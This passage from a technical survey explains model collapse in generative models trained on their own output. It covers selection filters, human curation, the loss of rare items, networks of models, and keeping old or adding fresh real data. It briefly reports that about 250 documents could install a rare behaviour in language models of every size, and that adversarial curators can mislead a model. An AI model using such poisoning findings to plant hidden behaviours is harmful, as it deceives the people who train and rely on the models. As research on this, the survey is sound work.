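With 10% real data and t = 0.01, 95% of a degree-10 component remains after one generation, and 66% remains in the limit of many generations. For a degree-100 component, 61% remains after one generation and 13% in the limit. For the mean, which has degree 1, 95% remains even in the limit.

Reducing the stopping time t from one generation to the next helps. With perfect networks and some new real data each round, any schedule that shrinks t to zero provably brings the chain back to the true distribution. Without new data, the smoothing depends on the sum of all the stopping times, which must stay finite, as with Σ 1/M_i. Shrinking them like 1/n is therefore too slow, but 1/n² is enough. In practice, smaller stopping times make the network's task harder, which limits how quickly developers can reduce them.

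In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the images lost fine detail over eight generations, especially when there was little real data. Early stopping causes drift, but the noise it leaves behind would have added fine detail to the pixels, so Khelifa and colleagues attribute the loss instead to the trained sampler, which smoothed the images slightly in every generation.

Noise can also hide the loss of a category's typical examples. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, repeatedly trained generators on pictures of clothing and added noise to some of the generated samples in every round. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The noise had pushed other items into the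 bag category while scattering the real bags.

### Selection that adds information

Temperature, truncation and beam search use only the model's own probabilities, so they cannot correct its mistakes. Filtering with a code test, a proof checker or a human judge can, because it adds information the model does not already contain. Selection improves a model if the outputs it keeps are closer to the goal than the ones it rejects. If the filter merely favors outputs the model already makes likely, or keeps selecting in the same direction after the model has reached the goal, it makes the outputs less varied without improving them.

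The top-half filter illustrates the second problem. Suppose the truth lies 1σ above the model's mean. The first selection moves the mean to 0.8σ, only 0.2σ from the truth. The second moves it to 1.28σ, past the truth. With repeated selection, the mean settles at 2.0σ, as far from the truth as it began, and no variety is left. A developer who stopped after one round would have a much more accurate mean, although the curve would already be too narrow.

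In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) distinguished a model's ability to produce correct answers from its ability to identify them. They trained a small network on 200,000 examples to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, a task where a computer can check every answer. The network's ordinary answers were within 1% of the correct values in 20.2% of cases. With beam search over 50 candidates, at least one candidate was right in 60.4% of cases, but the one to which the model assigned the highest probability was right in only 19.2%.

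They then trained new networks on the first network's ordinary answers. Even 10 million unchecked answers, 50 times the original training set, produced a worse model than the one that generated them. When a checker removed every wrong answer, accuracy nearly doubled.

Imperfect checkers can work too. Let φ be the chance that a checker keeps a correct answer and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. If the generator is wrong with probability p, correct answers outnumber wrong ones after checking as long as (1 − p)φ > pψ, which means

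p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

For a simple two-class problem with unlimited data, Feng and colleagues prove that this threshold separates complete success from complete failure. A checker that keeps 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has a threshold of 75%, so it can compensate for a generator that is wrong 70% of the time.

The threshold is less exact outside that setting. In the eigenvalue task, the retrained network began to beat its generator at a threshold of about 0.65. The paper describes this as close to the generator's error rate, but that rate was about 80%. At 0.65, the checker let through 54% of the wrong answers, and only about a third of the training answers were correct. That was still enough for the network to match its generator, perhaps because many wrong answers were close to correct, which can't happen in a two-class problem.

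### Random mistakes and blind spots

The imperfect checkers in that task made random mistakes, and each model went through one round of retraining. Over several rounds, the error rate depends heavily on whether a checker's mistakes are random or consistent. Suppose a generator is right 20% of the time and a checker passes every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. After one round, 17% of the kept answers are wrong. If the checker's mistakes are random, a second round cuts this to 1%. If the same kinds of wrong answer always pass, the checker also passes everything the second model produces, and the error stays at 17% however many rounds follow.

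Proof checkers come close to the ideal because they accept only valid proofs, although a valid proof may not prove what the user intended. A program can pass every code test and still fail on an untested input. Repeating the loop does not remove such programs, so a developer has to add new tests.

Even a perfect checker can narrow the training set. Suppose a model solves an easy problem in 90% of attempts and a hard one in 1%. If the developer keeps every correct solution, the easy problem ends up with 90 times as many examples. Keeping the same number of solutions for each problem avoids this. A perfect checker passes every correct solution to a given problem, so it leaves their relative frequencies unchanged apart from sampling error.

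A model that writes better summaries is not always better at selecting them. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 to summarise news, then compared ways of selecting its summaries for retraining. Choosing those that shared the most words with human-written summaries worked best. Training on the top eighth by that measure gave a better model than training on the full set with human summaries. Selection by a fine-tuned Llama-3, which wrote better summaries than Llama-2, worked about as well as random selection. Retraining on the summaries that Llama-2 itself selected gave a model that beat the original.

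That last result involved outside information, although it looks like self-improvement without any. Llama-2 was first trained on only an eighth of the articles, but it later selected from summaries of all of them, so the remaining articles supplied new information. It tended to select summaries of the new articles that were easy to learn from.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues) similarly concludes from theory that retraining does not collapse if an external verifier, such as a human or a better model, adds information. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (Han, Liang and colleagues, 2025) trains a filter on samples labelled good or bad, so that the samples it keeps pull the fitted parameters back towards those of the good samples. This works like the anchor in fine-tuning. The paper claims that this makes the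 error vanish even with a constant sample size, but its proof assumes that the random steps shrink to zero, which does not happen when the sample size is fixed. If the steps do not shrink, the pull keeps the error bounded but does not eliminate it. The chain also cannot become more accurate than the estimate from the labelled samples.

Developers can measure a recurring bias, which is an advantage over random error. Feng and colleagues describe a method that trains a diffusion model on generated images and then steers generation away from what that model has learned. The method comes from *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024). That paper distinguishes mitigating the decline, so that errors level off, from preventing it, so that later models are at least as good as the first. In its survey of earlier work, no closed loop without external knowledge achieved full prevention.

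### Human choice

People select generated images all the time. The image generator Midjourney has offered four versions for each request, and one public dataset contains only the versions that users chose to enlarge. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, model this as a choice among K outputs in which output x wins with a probability proportional to e^(r(x)). Here r(x) is a reward that measures how much people like x. When K is large, retraining on the winners gives

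new probability of x ∝ old probability of x × e^(r(x))

Repeatedly choosing outputs and retraining on them is close to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for fitting chatbots to human preferences. That method maximises a reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, and n rounds of choosing and retraining give the same result as a penalty of strength 1/n. Users who pick their favourite pictures therefore train future models to please them, even if nobody intends this.

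Suppose a Gaussian starts with variance σ² and the reward is −(x − u)²/(2σ²), which is highest at u. After n rounds, the variance is σ²/(n + 1) and the mean has moved n/(n + 1) of the distance to u. After ten rounds, 9% of the starting variance remains. The variance falls more slowly than under a fixed cutoff because rewards differ less as the outputs become more similar.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, for any reward r with an upper limit, the average of e^(r) rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^(r). The gains therefore end when all outputs have the same reward. If the first model gives some probability to the outputs with the highest reward it can reach, the loop converges to only those outputs, in their original proportions. It never produces anything that the first model could not, although a real network might generalise beyond its training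 examples.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, with an image classifier in place of human judges. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images and the simulated choices kept 2,500. When the reward was the classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes. In a second run, the reward was its confidence in any class. This reward did not favour any class by design, but the class shares still grew increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. Mixing in real images kept the classes roughly balanced while the reward still rose.

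Human judges have similar hidden preferences. In one dataset of rated images, most raters came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, according to its documentation. Judges can also mislead a model deliberately, and *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data did not protect a model against such selections. People's tastes may also change in response to what models show them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses that feedback and identifies preference drift as a risk alongside the loss of diversity.

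### Filters with a narrow view

A filter can also narrow a model when nobody prefers certain outputs, because the filter's reference data are incomplete. A hospital that compares generated scans with those of its own patients will reject realistic scans of conditions it has never treated. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* proves that, in a Gaussian loop, keeping the samples nearest to a fixed target shrinks the variance to zero even if the developer never discards earlier data.

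Keeping the earlier data slows the loss of variance. Suppose each generation draws unlimited samples and keeps the half nearest the mean, which has 14% of the variance. If each generation trains only on the newest selection, 14% of the original variance is left after one round and a few billionths after ten. If every selection is added to a pool that still contains the real data, 14% is left after ten rounds and 2% after a hundred. The variance then falls roughly as n^(−0.86), where n is the number of rounds, instead of exponentially.

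The same work tested filters on diffusion models, with ten parties each holding a skewed part of the real images. In each round, a filter kept one in four generated images. After ten rounds on CIFAR-10, choosing images at random gave a Fréchet inception distance (a standard measure of error for image generators, where lower is better) of 106. Keeping the images closest to the centre of a skewed reference gave 116, and matching the reference's covariance gave 115. Both filters also did worse than random choice on a second dataset, but better on a set of celebrity faces, perhaps because even a skewed sample of faces covers most of the features faces share. Two methods that let the parties build a shared reference without exchanging their images reduced the error on CIFAR-10 to 85 and 71.

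## Rare facts, many topics and several models

A Gaussian cannot lose its tails while keeping the rest of its shape, because its mean and variance determine the whole curve. In a sample of 100 draws, there is a 76% chance that none lies more than three standard deviations from the mean. A Gaussian fitted to such a sample still puts about 0.27% of its probability beyond three of its own standard deviations, so a later sample can easily contain an extreme value again.

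Most facts follow no such formula. For example, nobody can work out a minor poet's birthday from the birthdays of other poets. If 0.27% of the sentences in a text corpus state a fact, a sample of 100 sentences has the same 76% probability of missing it. A model that copies the sample's frequencies then gives the fact a probability of zero, so no later sample from that model will contain it. The single-Gaussian analysis therefore underestimates the loss of anything a model has to learn example by example.

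### Effective counts

Text is closer to a mixture of many items, such as words, phrases, facts or whole topics. An item with share q appears about Mq times among M samples. This number is the item's effective count, written λ in this section. A fact recorded on only one web page can have an effective count of one even when a model is trained on trillions of tokens.

Suppose each topic has its own bell curve and each sample is labeled with its topic. The earlier results then apply to each topic, with λ in place of M. With a million samples per generation, a topic that makes up one ten-thousandth of the data has an effective count λ of 100. Its median variance halves after about 69 generations, whereas halving would take about 693,000 generations for a single curve fitted to all the data.

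Some evidence suggests that, in real models, the number of examples matters more than their share of the training data. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) cites an experiment on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, in which about 250 documents were enough to install a rare behaviour at every size. The largest models trained on twenty times as much data as the smallest, so the documents' share was a twentieth as large, but they worked just as well.

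### The walk of a rare item

Suppose an item has K copies in the current dataset of M samples. The fitted model gives it probability K/M, so the number of copies in the next dataset is binomial, with mean K and variance close to K. The count therefore follows a random walk with a typical step of √K, which is about 10 copies per generation for an item with 100 copies and about one for an item with a single copy.

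Repeated resampling of word frequencies is exactly Wright–Fisher drift, population geneticists' standard model of how gene variants spread or vanish by chance in a finite population. Riis (2026) proves this in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, and *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes* (2025) also connects model collapse with genetic drift.

The count of a rare item neither rises nor falls on average, but once it reaches zero it stays there. The chance that a sample contains no copy of the item is (1 − q)^M, or about e^(−λ). The mean of a bell curve, by contrast, can move on from any value as long as the curve has any width left.

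How long does an item last? Suresh and colleagues answer this with a recursion. When an item is rare and M is large, each copy leaves a random number of copies in the next dataset. This number averages 1 and follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare independent events. Let g_n be the chance that a single copy still has descendants n − 1 rounds later. Then g_1 = 1, and

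g_{n+1} = 1 − e^(−g_n)

The first resampling produces λ copies on average, and each has a chance g_n of leaving descendants after the remaining n − 1 rounds. The number of copies that succeed is again Poisson, with mean λg_n, so

chance that the item survives n generations ≈ 1 − e^(−λ g_n)

Suresh and colleagues show that g_n always lies between 1/n and 3/n. For large n it is close to 2/n. The survival formula is exact if the size of each dataset is drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean M, and it is a lower bound if every dataset has exactly M samples.

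| Effective count λ | Gone after 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% | 82% | 98% |
| 100 | practically never | 3 in 100 million | 14% | 82% |
| 1,000 | practically never | practically never | practically never | 14% |

An item with ten times as many copies lasts about ten times as long. Half of the items with λ copies disappear within a little under 3λ generations, except the very rarest, which disappear faster.

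The same loop can therefore keep common material very stable while losing most of its rarest items. With a million samples per generation, the typical error in an overall mean after ten generations is about 0.003σ. An item that started with 100 copies is almost certain to survive those ten generations, but only 16% of the items that started with one copy do.

Those survivors make the loss hard to see. The expected count of each item stays at 1, so the 16% that remain must average about six copies each. A developer who measured the share of output made up of originally rare items would find no change on average, even though five in six of those items had disappeared. Similarly, in the Gaussian case, a few runs whose variance has grown offset the losses in the others when the variance is averaged across runs.

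Suresh and colleagues tested their bounds on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, with a million tokens per generation. The theory covers single words, but its predictions for the number of surviving items were also close for models of longer word sequences. A second test used 1,000 items and 1,000 samples per generation, with frequencies following Zipf's law, a common description of word frequencies. For the simplest version of that law, in which the item of rank r has a frequency proportional to 1/r, the formula predicts that only about 96 of the 1,000 items survive ten generations and that the lost items made up about 43% of the original text. With a million samples per generation, all 1,000 would survive.

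Only data from outside the loop can restore an item once it is lost. Gilestro points out that m fresh real examples include an item with share q with probability 1 − e^(−mq). If a fact appears in one example in 10,000, each generation's 10,000 fresh examples have a 63% chance of including it. The examples must also cover the right topic. In a simulation with 1,000 items in ten topics, a fixed amount of real data devoted to one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while the same amount spread over all ten preserved 7%.

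### Losing the alternatives within a context

A language model learns which tokens follow which contexts, and each context has its own effective count. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, study one context under replace, so M here is the number of times that context appears in each generation's data. They ask when "total collapse" occurs, meaning the model has only one continuation left.

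As with the list of word frequencies, total collapse is certain in the long run, and a token's chance of being the survivor equals its original probability. The expected time to collapse has a lower bound proportional to M and an upper bound proportional to M². For two equally likely continuations and M = 100, these bounds are 100 and 4,951 generations. Seddik and colleagues found in simulations that the time grows roughly in proportion to M, and the standard approximation from population genetics gives about 139 generations in this case. They also note that a language has so many contexts that each one gets few samples. A context that appears ten times per generation would lose one of two equally likely continuations after 10 to 15 generations on average, however large the whole dataset is.

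Bounds on total collapse are of little use for predicting what happens to individual rare items, because they concern the point at which only one item remains. For an item with one copy among a million samples, Seddik and colleagues' result implies that the chance of its still being present after ten generations, alongside other items, is between 0.0004% and 100%, while the formula of Suresh and colleagues gives 16%.

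Phrases are rarer than the words in them, so they have smaller effective counts and disappear earlier. Riis illustrates this with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, fitted to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. The model produced 120,000 tokens in each of ten generations. When it had no data for a two-word context, it used the last word alone. Rare contexts vanished over the generations, so this happened more often and the text became more generic, though it stayed fluent. Checking only the vocabulary would miss much of this loss, because the words of a distinctive phrase usually survive in other sentences.

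### Do networks protect rare items by generalising?

All of this assumes a model that copies the frequencies in its sample. A neural network instead shares parameters across items, so examples of one item also change what it learns about similar ones. For example, a network trained on thousands of regular English verbs can form the past tense of a verb that appeared in its training data only in the present. If related examples support a rare item in this way, its effective count is larger than the number of its own copies, and it may reappear even after a sample contains no copies of it.

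A simple model shows how far this protection goes. Suppose that each refit moves a fraction ε of the probability towards a guess based on general patterns, and that this guess gives the item a share π. Then

average share after n generations = π + (1 − ε)^n (q − π)

The item can now come back after a generation that missed it, but its average share moves towards π, which may be far from its true share q. For the regular verb, π is close to q, so generalising preserves the item with little distortion. For the poet's birthday, a network that has learned only the general form of birthdays can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the 365 possible dates. The right date then returns with a probability of about 0.3%, the same as each of the 364 wrong ones.

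Gilestro ran small networks through the loop on artificial data with a known distribution. Two networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen. They collapsed more slowly than pure resampling predicts, as the argument from generalisation would suggest, but false variants also persisted in their output. An image autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and reconstructs them, concentrated on its most common outputs and collapsed faster than pure resampling predicts. When trained on handwritten digits without any real data, it went from thirty kinds of image to one within fifteen generations.

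These results also show that counting surviving items can mislead, because a network that generalises may give every item some probability and still get the proportions badly wrong. Gilestro therefore judged the sequence networks by their KL divergence from the true distribution.

The slower collapse in networks that generate sequences, as language models do, is weak reassurance because those networks were small and their data artificial. The GPT-2 models trained on radiology reports lost nearly all their vocabulary in four generations, although pretraining had given them plenty to generalise from. Filters and low-temperature sampling can easily outweigh the benefit, because they remove rare items before the next model is trained. Whether a network protects its rare items seems to depend on the network, the item and the sampling settings, so it has to be measured.

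### Forecasting the loss from single generations

Zhang and colleagues developed a way to make that measurement without running a long chain of models for every setting. They study generators that train on 128 examples per round for six rounds. A fixed number of the examples are fresh real data, and the previous model generates the rest. One category is rare, and its most typical examples form its "core". A chain fails if the core ends with less than half its true share.

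The forecast separates chance from learning. The chance part needs no experiment because, given the previous model, the number of rare examples in the next training set is a sum of independent binomial counts, one for each source of data. The learning part requires training a network once on each of many datasets with known counts and recording how much of its output is rare. The contents of these datasets come partly from a few short pilot chains. Combining the two parts gives the probability of moving from any count to any other in one generation. Repeating this calculation six times gives the risk of failure.

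In a first check on an idealised learner, covering 2,178 settings, the risk forecast from exact counts differed from the simulated risk by 0.49 percentage points on average. Replacing the exact counts with a Gaussian approximation raised the error to 1.85 points. A Gaussian fits poorly when an item's effective count is six or seven, because the count's distribution is lopsided and stops at zero.

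The next test used ten kinds of generator on two-dimensional data. For nine of them, the average error was between 2.6 and 5.7 points. The standard version of DDIM, a diffusion method that generates without adding fresh noise at each step, had an error of 16.4 points because its output changed from round to round in a way that single fits did not capture. By the sixth round, 47% of its outputs on the rare side were outliers. Stopping the sampling early removed most of these outliers and reduced the error to 4.9 points.

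Zhang and colleagues then used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with T-shirts as the common category and bags as the rare one. Some chains added noise to the generated images before the next round. The comparison also included a forecast for a learner that copies the proportions in its training data, as the frequency list of Suresh and colleagues does.

| Real examples per round, out of 128 | Noise added | Observed failures | Forecast | Forecast if the learner copied proportions |
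|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 42.2% | 35.0% | 21.7% |
| 72 | No | 8.9% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| 72 | Yes | 35.4% | 34.6% | 21.0% |
| 112 | Yes | 7.8% | 10.3% | 4.7% |

The calibrated forecasts were off by 3.1 points on average and the copying forecasts by 10.8. The copying forecasts underestimated the losses. Even without added noise, the real generator lost its typical bags about twice as often as a learner that copied proportions would have. This matters for the argument about generalisation, because training a network here made the rare category more likely to be lost.

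The method has to be calibrated for the exact process in use. Fits made without noise predicted a failure rate of 8.8% for the third row of the table, but the observed rate was 35.4%. Zhang and colleagues also tried a quick check for the kind of change that made the DDIM forecast fail. The check detected that large failure, but was less reliable when they used it in advance on new generators. Four generators passed, and only two of them then met every accuracy criterion. The other two missed on one or two borderline settings.

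Compute is a larger obstacle for language models. In one comparison on the clothing images, the method needed 5,694 single-generation fits to reach an error of about 4 points. A rival method used more than three times as many fits, on full chains, and had a higher error of 6.4 points. Thousands of fits are feasible for a tiny image generator but not for a large language model. The counting half of the method takes almost no compute at any scale, though, and it gives a first estimate of which facts are at risk.

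### Several chains and shared output

The analysis so far has covered a single chain of models trained on its own output. On the web, many models contribute text, and an item that one model has lost may survive in another. If five separate chains each start with one copy of an item, each chain has a 16% chance of still having it after ten generations, but the chance that at least one of the five does is 58%. Gilestro's simulations show that this benefit shrinks as the models become more alike.

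How the next model uses the five models' output also matters. Suppose one of the five produces the item five times per generation and the others never do. If a new model trains on an equal mixture of their output, with the same total number of samples, its training data will contain the item once on average, with a 37% chance of not containing it at all. Gilestro compares this to blending inheritance, the old theory that offspring are an average of their parents, under which any rare trait is soon diluted. In Gilestro's experiments, averaging the parents' output cancelled the benefit of having several parents, but combining it in a way that kept each parent's strongest contribution preserved that benefit.

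If five new models replace the five old ones and each trains on the mixture, the dilution doesn't lower the chance that the item survives in at least one model, which is still about 58%. Each copy still has one successor on average, as in separate chains, but the successor can appear in any of the five new models.

The random walk of a mean behaves similarly. Let K models each train on M samples, drawn in equal parts from all K of them. Every new model starts from the group's average and adds its own sampling error. The models therefore stay close together, typically within a few multiples of σ/√M, while the average itself wanders with variance

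σ² n / (KM)

A group of K models that share data acts like one chain with K times as many samples, so it still collapses, but K times more slowly.

### Which models in a network collapse

Real networks are less regular than this. A small model may learn from one large model, which learns from human text and from several competitors. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent such arrangements as directed graphs, with an arrow from each source of data to each model that trains on it. They say a model collapses if the ratio of its error to that of a model trained on the same number of real examples grows without limit.

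Some sources never change, such as an archive of human text or a model that nobody retrains. Call these stable. Wu and colleagues prove that a retrained model collapses in exactly two cases:

- no chain of arrows leads to it from any stable source;
- a chain of arrows leads to it from another model of that kind.

The proof covers linear regression and a broad class of other estimators, including logistic regression. It assumes that every arrow keeps supplying at least a fixed fraction of the data. The regression version also requires the datasets to grow more slowly than the number of generations. Without a limit on growth, a closed group could avoid collapse by using ever larger samples.

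A model can thus train only on generated data and remain stable, provided that all of its suppliers depend only on stable sources. Training mostly on human data does not guarantee stability. In one example, three models train only on each other, and a fourth trains on human data plus the output of one of the three. All four collapse for any human share of the fourth model's data below 100%.

The Gaussian mean shows why, and how fast. Suppose that a model takes a share w of its M samples from a closed chain whose mean has variance σ²n/M, and the rest from real data. The model inherits w times the error of the chain, so its own expected squared error is about

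(σ²/M) × (1 + w²n)

The squared error grows without limit for any w above zero, where w is the share of data that comes from the closed chain. It takes 100 generations to double when w is 10%, and four when w is 50%. The theorem of Wu and colleagues separates the models that eventually collapse from those that never do, but for a forecast over a few generations, the size of w matters more than whether it is exactly zero.

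Small changes in the graph can have large effects. Wu and colleagues compare two networks, each with five models and one source of real data. In the first, one model stays fixed and the other four learn from it, directly or through each other, and none collapses. The second adds a single arrow, so the fixed model now retrains on the output of one of the other four. This leaves the real data as the only stable source, supplying just one model directly, and all five models collapse. In simulated regressions, errors in the first network stayed below five times the benchmark. In the second they grew roughly linearly, and the worst exceeded 80 times the benchmark after 50 rounds.

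They repeated the comparison with image generators trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, sending 5,000 images along each arrow in each round. Relative error again stabilized in the first arrangement and kept rising in the second, although the theory does not cover these networks.

Closed groups are probably uncommon among large language models, because nearly all of them train partly on human text. They are more likely in narrow fields, where a few models may train on one another's synthetic medical records or solutions to specialised problems. A loop can also form between models that produce different media, even if neither trains on its own kind of output. *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (2025) analyses a text model and an image model that shape each other's training data.

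### Models that become alike

Models that avoid collapse can still become more alike. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) found in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* that training on other models' output can introduce a model to concepts missing from its own data, but can also make the models perform more alike on the tasks they share.

Two bell curves are enough to show the second effect. Suppose that one model has real data with mean a and the other has real data with mean b, and that each takes a share w of its training data from the other. With large samples, their means settle at values whose difference is

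(1 − w)/(1 + w) × (a − b)

| Share of data from the other model, w | Share of the original difference that remains |
|---|---|
| 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 5% |

Both models have a permanent supply of real data, so neither collapses by Wu and colleagues' definition. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) studies when larger networks of this type, in which each model combines its own real data with the output of others, converge and how much diversity remains. In the two-model case, the remaining diversity depends only on w. When w is 50%, the models lose two-thirds of the difference between them, and larger samples do not restore it.

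## Keeping old data and adding new human data

Developers can shorten the steps of the random walk by keeping earlier data, and pull it back towards the true distribution by adding new human data. Both methods work well against sampling error, but neither fully removes a bias that recurs in every generation. This difference between sampling error and bias explains much of the disagreement over whether a small amount of generated data is harmless or ruins a model.

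### Keeping everything

Under accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/n of the pool that the nth model trains on, so its sampling error moves the mean 1/n as far as it would under replace:

μ_n = μ_{n−1} + σ_{n−1} Z_n / (n√M)

Adding up the squared step lengths gives

Var(μ_n) ≈ (σ²/M) (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. It is already 1.25 for the second model and 1.55 for the tenth, so most of the error comes early. In the example of adult heights with M = 1,000, the hundredth model's average is typically off by 0.28 cm, compared with 2.2 cm under replace and 0.22 cm for the first fit.

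When new data are added to the old, the training set grows only linearly. Linear growth was not enough to stop collapse when the whole dataset was redrawn every round, but here the old examples stay unchanged, so only the newest batch adds error.

For the Gaussian, *Collapse or Thrive?* gives the exact limit. The expected fitted variance falls to

σ² × sin(π/√M) / (π/√M)

which is about σ²(1 − π²/(6M)). With M = 100, the loop loses 1.6% of the variance over infinitely many generations, and the first fit alone accounts for 1% of that. The lost spread reappears as scatter in the fitted means, just as it does under replace with maximum likelihood. (The paper defines its variance estimate with the unbiased divisor, but the formula is the one for maximum likelihood.)

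Gerstgrasser and colleagues first proved the π²/6 limit for linear regression. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extended it to a large class of models that includes logistic regression. A model at any generation is therefore at least as accurate as a first model trained on 60% as many real examples. The π²/6 limit also applies to the expected KL error. If the d/(2M) rule held at 20 tokens per parameter, the tenth model would have an error of 0.039 nats per token if data accumulated and 0.25 if each generation's data replaced the last.

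Dey and Donoho fix the number of generations and then let M grow, so their proof does not show how large M must be for a long chain. Barzilai and Shamir answer that for maximum likelihood. If a model has d parameters and

M ≥ c (ln n + 1)² ln²(7dn/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the nth model's parameters are within C√(ln(4d/δ)/M) of the true ones. The constants c and C depend on the model. The required sample size grows so slowly with n that the real share of the pool can shrink almost to nothing while the error stays small.

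Barzilai and Shamir's theorem requires that different parameters give different distributions and that every distribution allow the same outcomes. Near the true parameters, the logarithm of the probability must also vary smoothly with the parameters, and the data must carry information about every one of them. The fast-collapsing counterexamples violate these conditions, and in the worst of them the second fit fails with a fixed probability. They argue that neural networks mostly satisfy the conditions, at least approximately. This is plausible for smoothness, and also for the shared outcomes, because a language model gives every token some probability. It is less plausible for the requirement that the data carry information about every parameter, since the data barely constrain many combinations of a large network's parameters.

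Training on all the accumulated data also takes more computing power each round. *Collapse or Thrive?* therefore tested training each model on a fixed-size sample of the pool. Errors rose faster than when models trained on the whole pool, and often levelled off at a higher value. Dey and Donoho simulated a million such chains for 100 generations and could not tell whether the error stops growing.

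For a Gaussian mean with large M, each round adds two sampling errors, one from choosing the training examples and one from generating the new batch. Both enter the pool with a weight of about 1/n, so the squared weights again have a finite sum. The squared error of the fitted mean settles at π²/2 − 2, or about 2.9, times that of the first fit.

### A walk that returns

Now suppose that developers delete old data but include some new human data every time. Let r be the real share of each generation's M examples. The real part is centred on μ and the generated part on μ_n, so

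μ_{n+1} − μ = (1 − r)(μ_n − μ) + new sampling error

Each generation removes a fraction r of the old error and adds a new one with variance of about σ²/M. The two effects balance when the variance of the fitted mean reaches

(σ²/M) / [1 − (1 − r)²]

At r = 0.1 this is 5.3σ²/M. The walk keeps moving but stays near the truth. An old error halves in about 6.6 generations when 10% of the data are real, and in about 69 generations when 1% are.

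He, Xu and Cheng (2025) derive a more general version of this formula in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*. They study deletion partly because privacy laws can limit how long a company keeps personal data. They show that generated data can be useful in this setting. At r = 0.1, a developer who trained only on the newest real examples would have a squared error of 10σ²/M, almost twice that of the mixture. The mixture does better because the previous model's output contains some information from real examples that the developer has since deleted.

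A developer who can tell the two kinds of data apart can do better by giving the real examples extra weight. If k is the number of real examples per generated one, the best constant weight for the real part as a whole is

w = (√(k² + 4k) − k) / 2

and the squared error of the mean settles at wσ²/(rM).

| Real share of each training set | Best total weight on real data | Squared error, real data only | Squared error, equal weight per example | Squared error, best weight |
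|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 28% | 10 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 100 | 50 | 9.6 |

Giving real data extra weight barely reduces the squared error when half of the data are real, but reduces it by a factor of five when only 1% are. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight for the real data is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) finds the same number for regression models with more parameters than examples, when training picks the smallest coefficients that fit the data exactly.

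The expected squared error of the fitted variance is also infinite unless the real data get a weight of more than about 1/m, where m is the number of generated examples per round. Rare runs with very large variances again dominate this average.

Even the best constant weight leaves an error that more generations cannot remove, because the developer keeps deleting real data. He, Xu and Cheng show that if the weight is chosen for a known number of generations T, and each round has enough generated data, the squared error falls like (ln T)/T, nearly as fast as the 1/T for a developer who keeps every real example.

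In the Gaussian loop, any positive share of real data keeps the mean from drifting away, but other models may need a minimum share. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) derive guarantees on the rate of human data needed for distributions over a list of categories, such as word frequencies. They point out that an earlier bound on this rate can become meaningless when there are very many categories, because it used Euclidean distance.

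### One real example per generation

In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) found that a single outside example per generation can be enough to prevent collapse, however many generated examples accompany it. A larger team published the work in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026, according to ICTP, the physics institute in Trieste where Marsili works. King's College London, in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, presented the work as a way to prevent a "potentially disastrous scenario".

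The result holds for many exponential families, a class of models that includes the Gaussian and the Poisson distribution. The effect of one real example per generation builds up over repeated fits, even though one example among a million barely changes a single fit. One real example among M moves the mean a fraction 1/M of the way back to its true value in each generation, which adds up to a large correction after M generations. Sampling error also takes about M generations to move the mean by σ. Larger samples slow both processes equally, so they don't change the final balance between them.

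For a Gaussian fitted by maximum likelihood, with R new real examples per generation and a much larger number of generated ones, the balance is

squared error of the mean = σ² / (2R + 1)

expected fitted variance = σ² × 2R / (2R + 1)

With one real example per generation, the mean is typically off by 0.58σ, or 4 cm in the example of heights, and a third of the variance is missing on average. With a thousand, the mean is typically off by 0.02σ. One real example per generation therefore prevents collapse in the sense of vanishing variance or endlessly growing error, but the model is poor. Its accuracy depends on the number of real examples per generation, and adding generated ones does not improve it.

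The Gaussian case also requires a different real example each time. If the developer reused one number, the loop would converge to that number and lose all its variance. Jangjoo and colleagues tested their result on the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet made of spins that point up or down. Without outside data, a version whose spins don't interact ends with all spins up or all down. Adding one configuration with two spins up and eight down prevented this, because that single example contained both directions.

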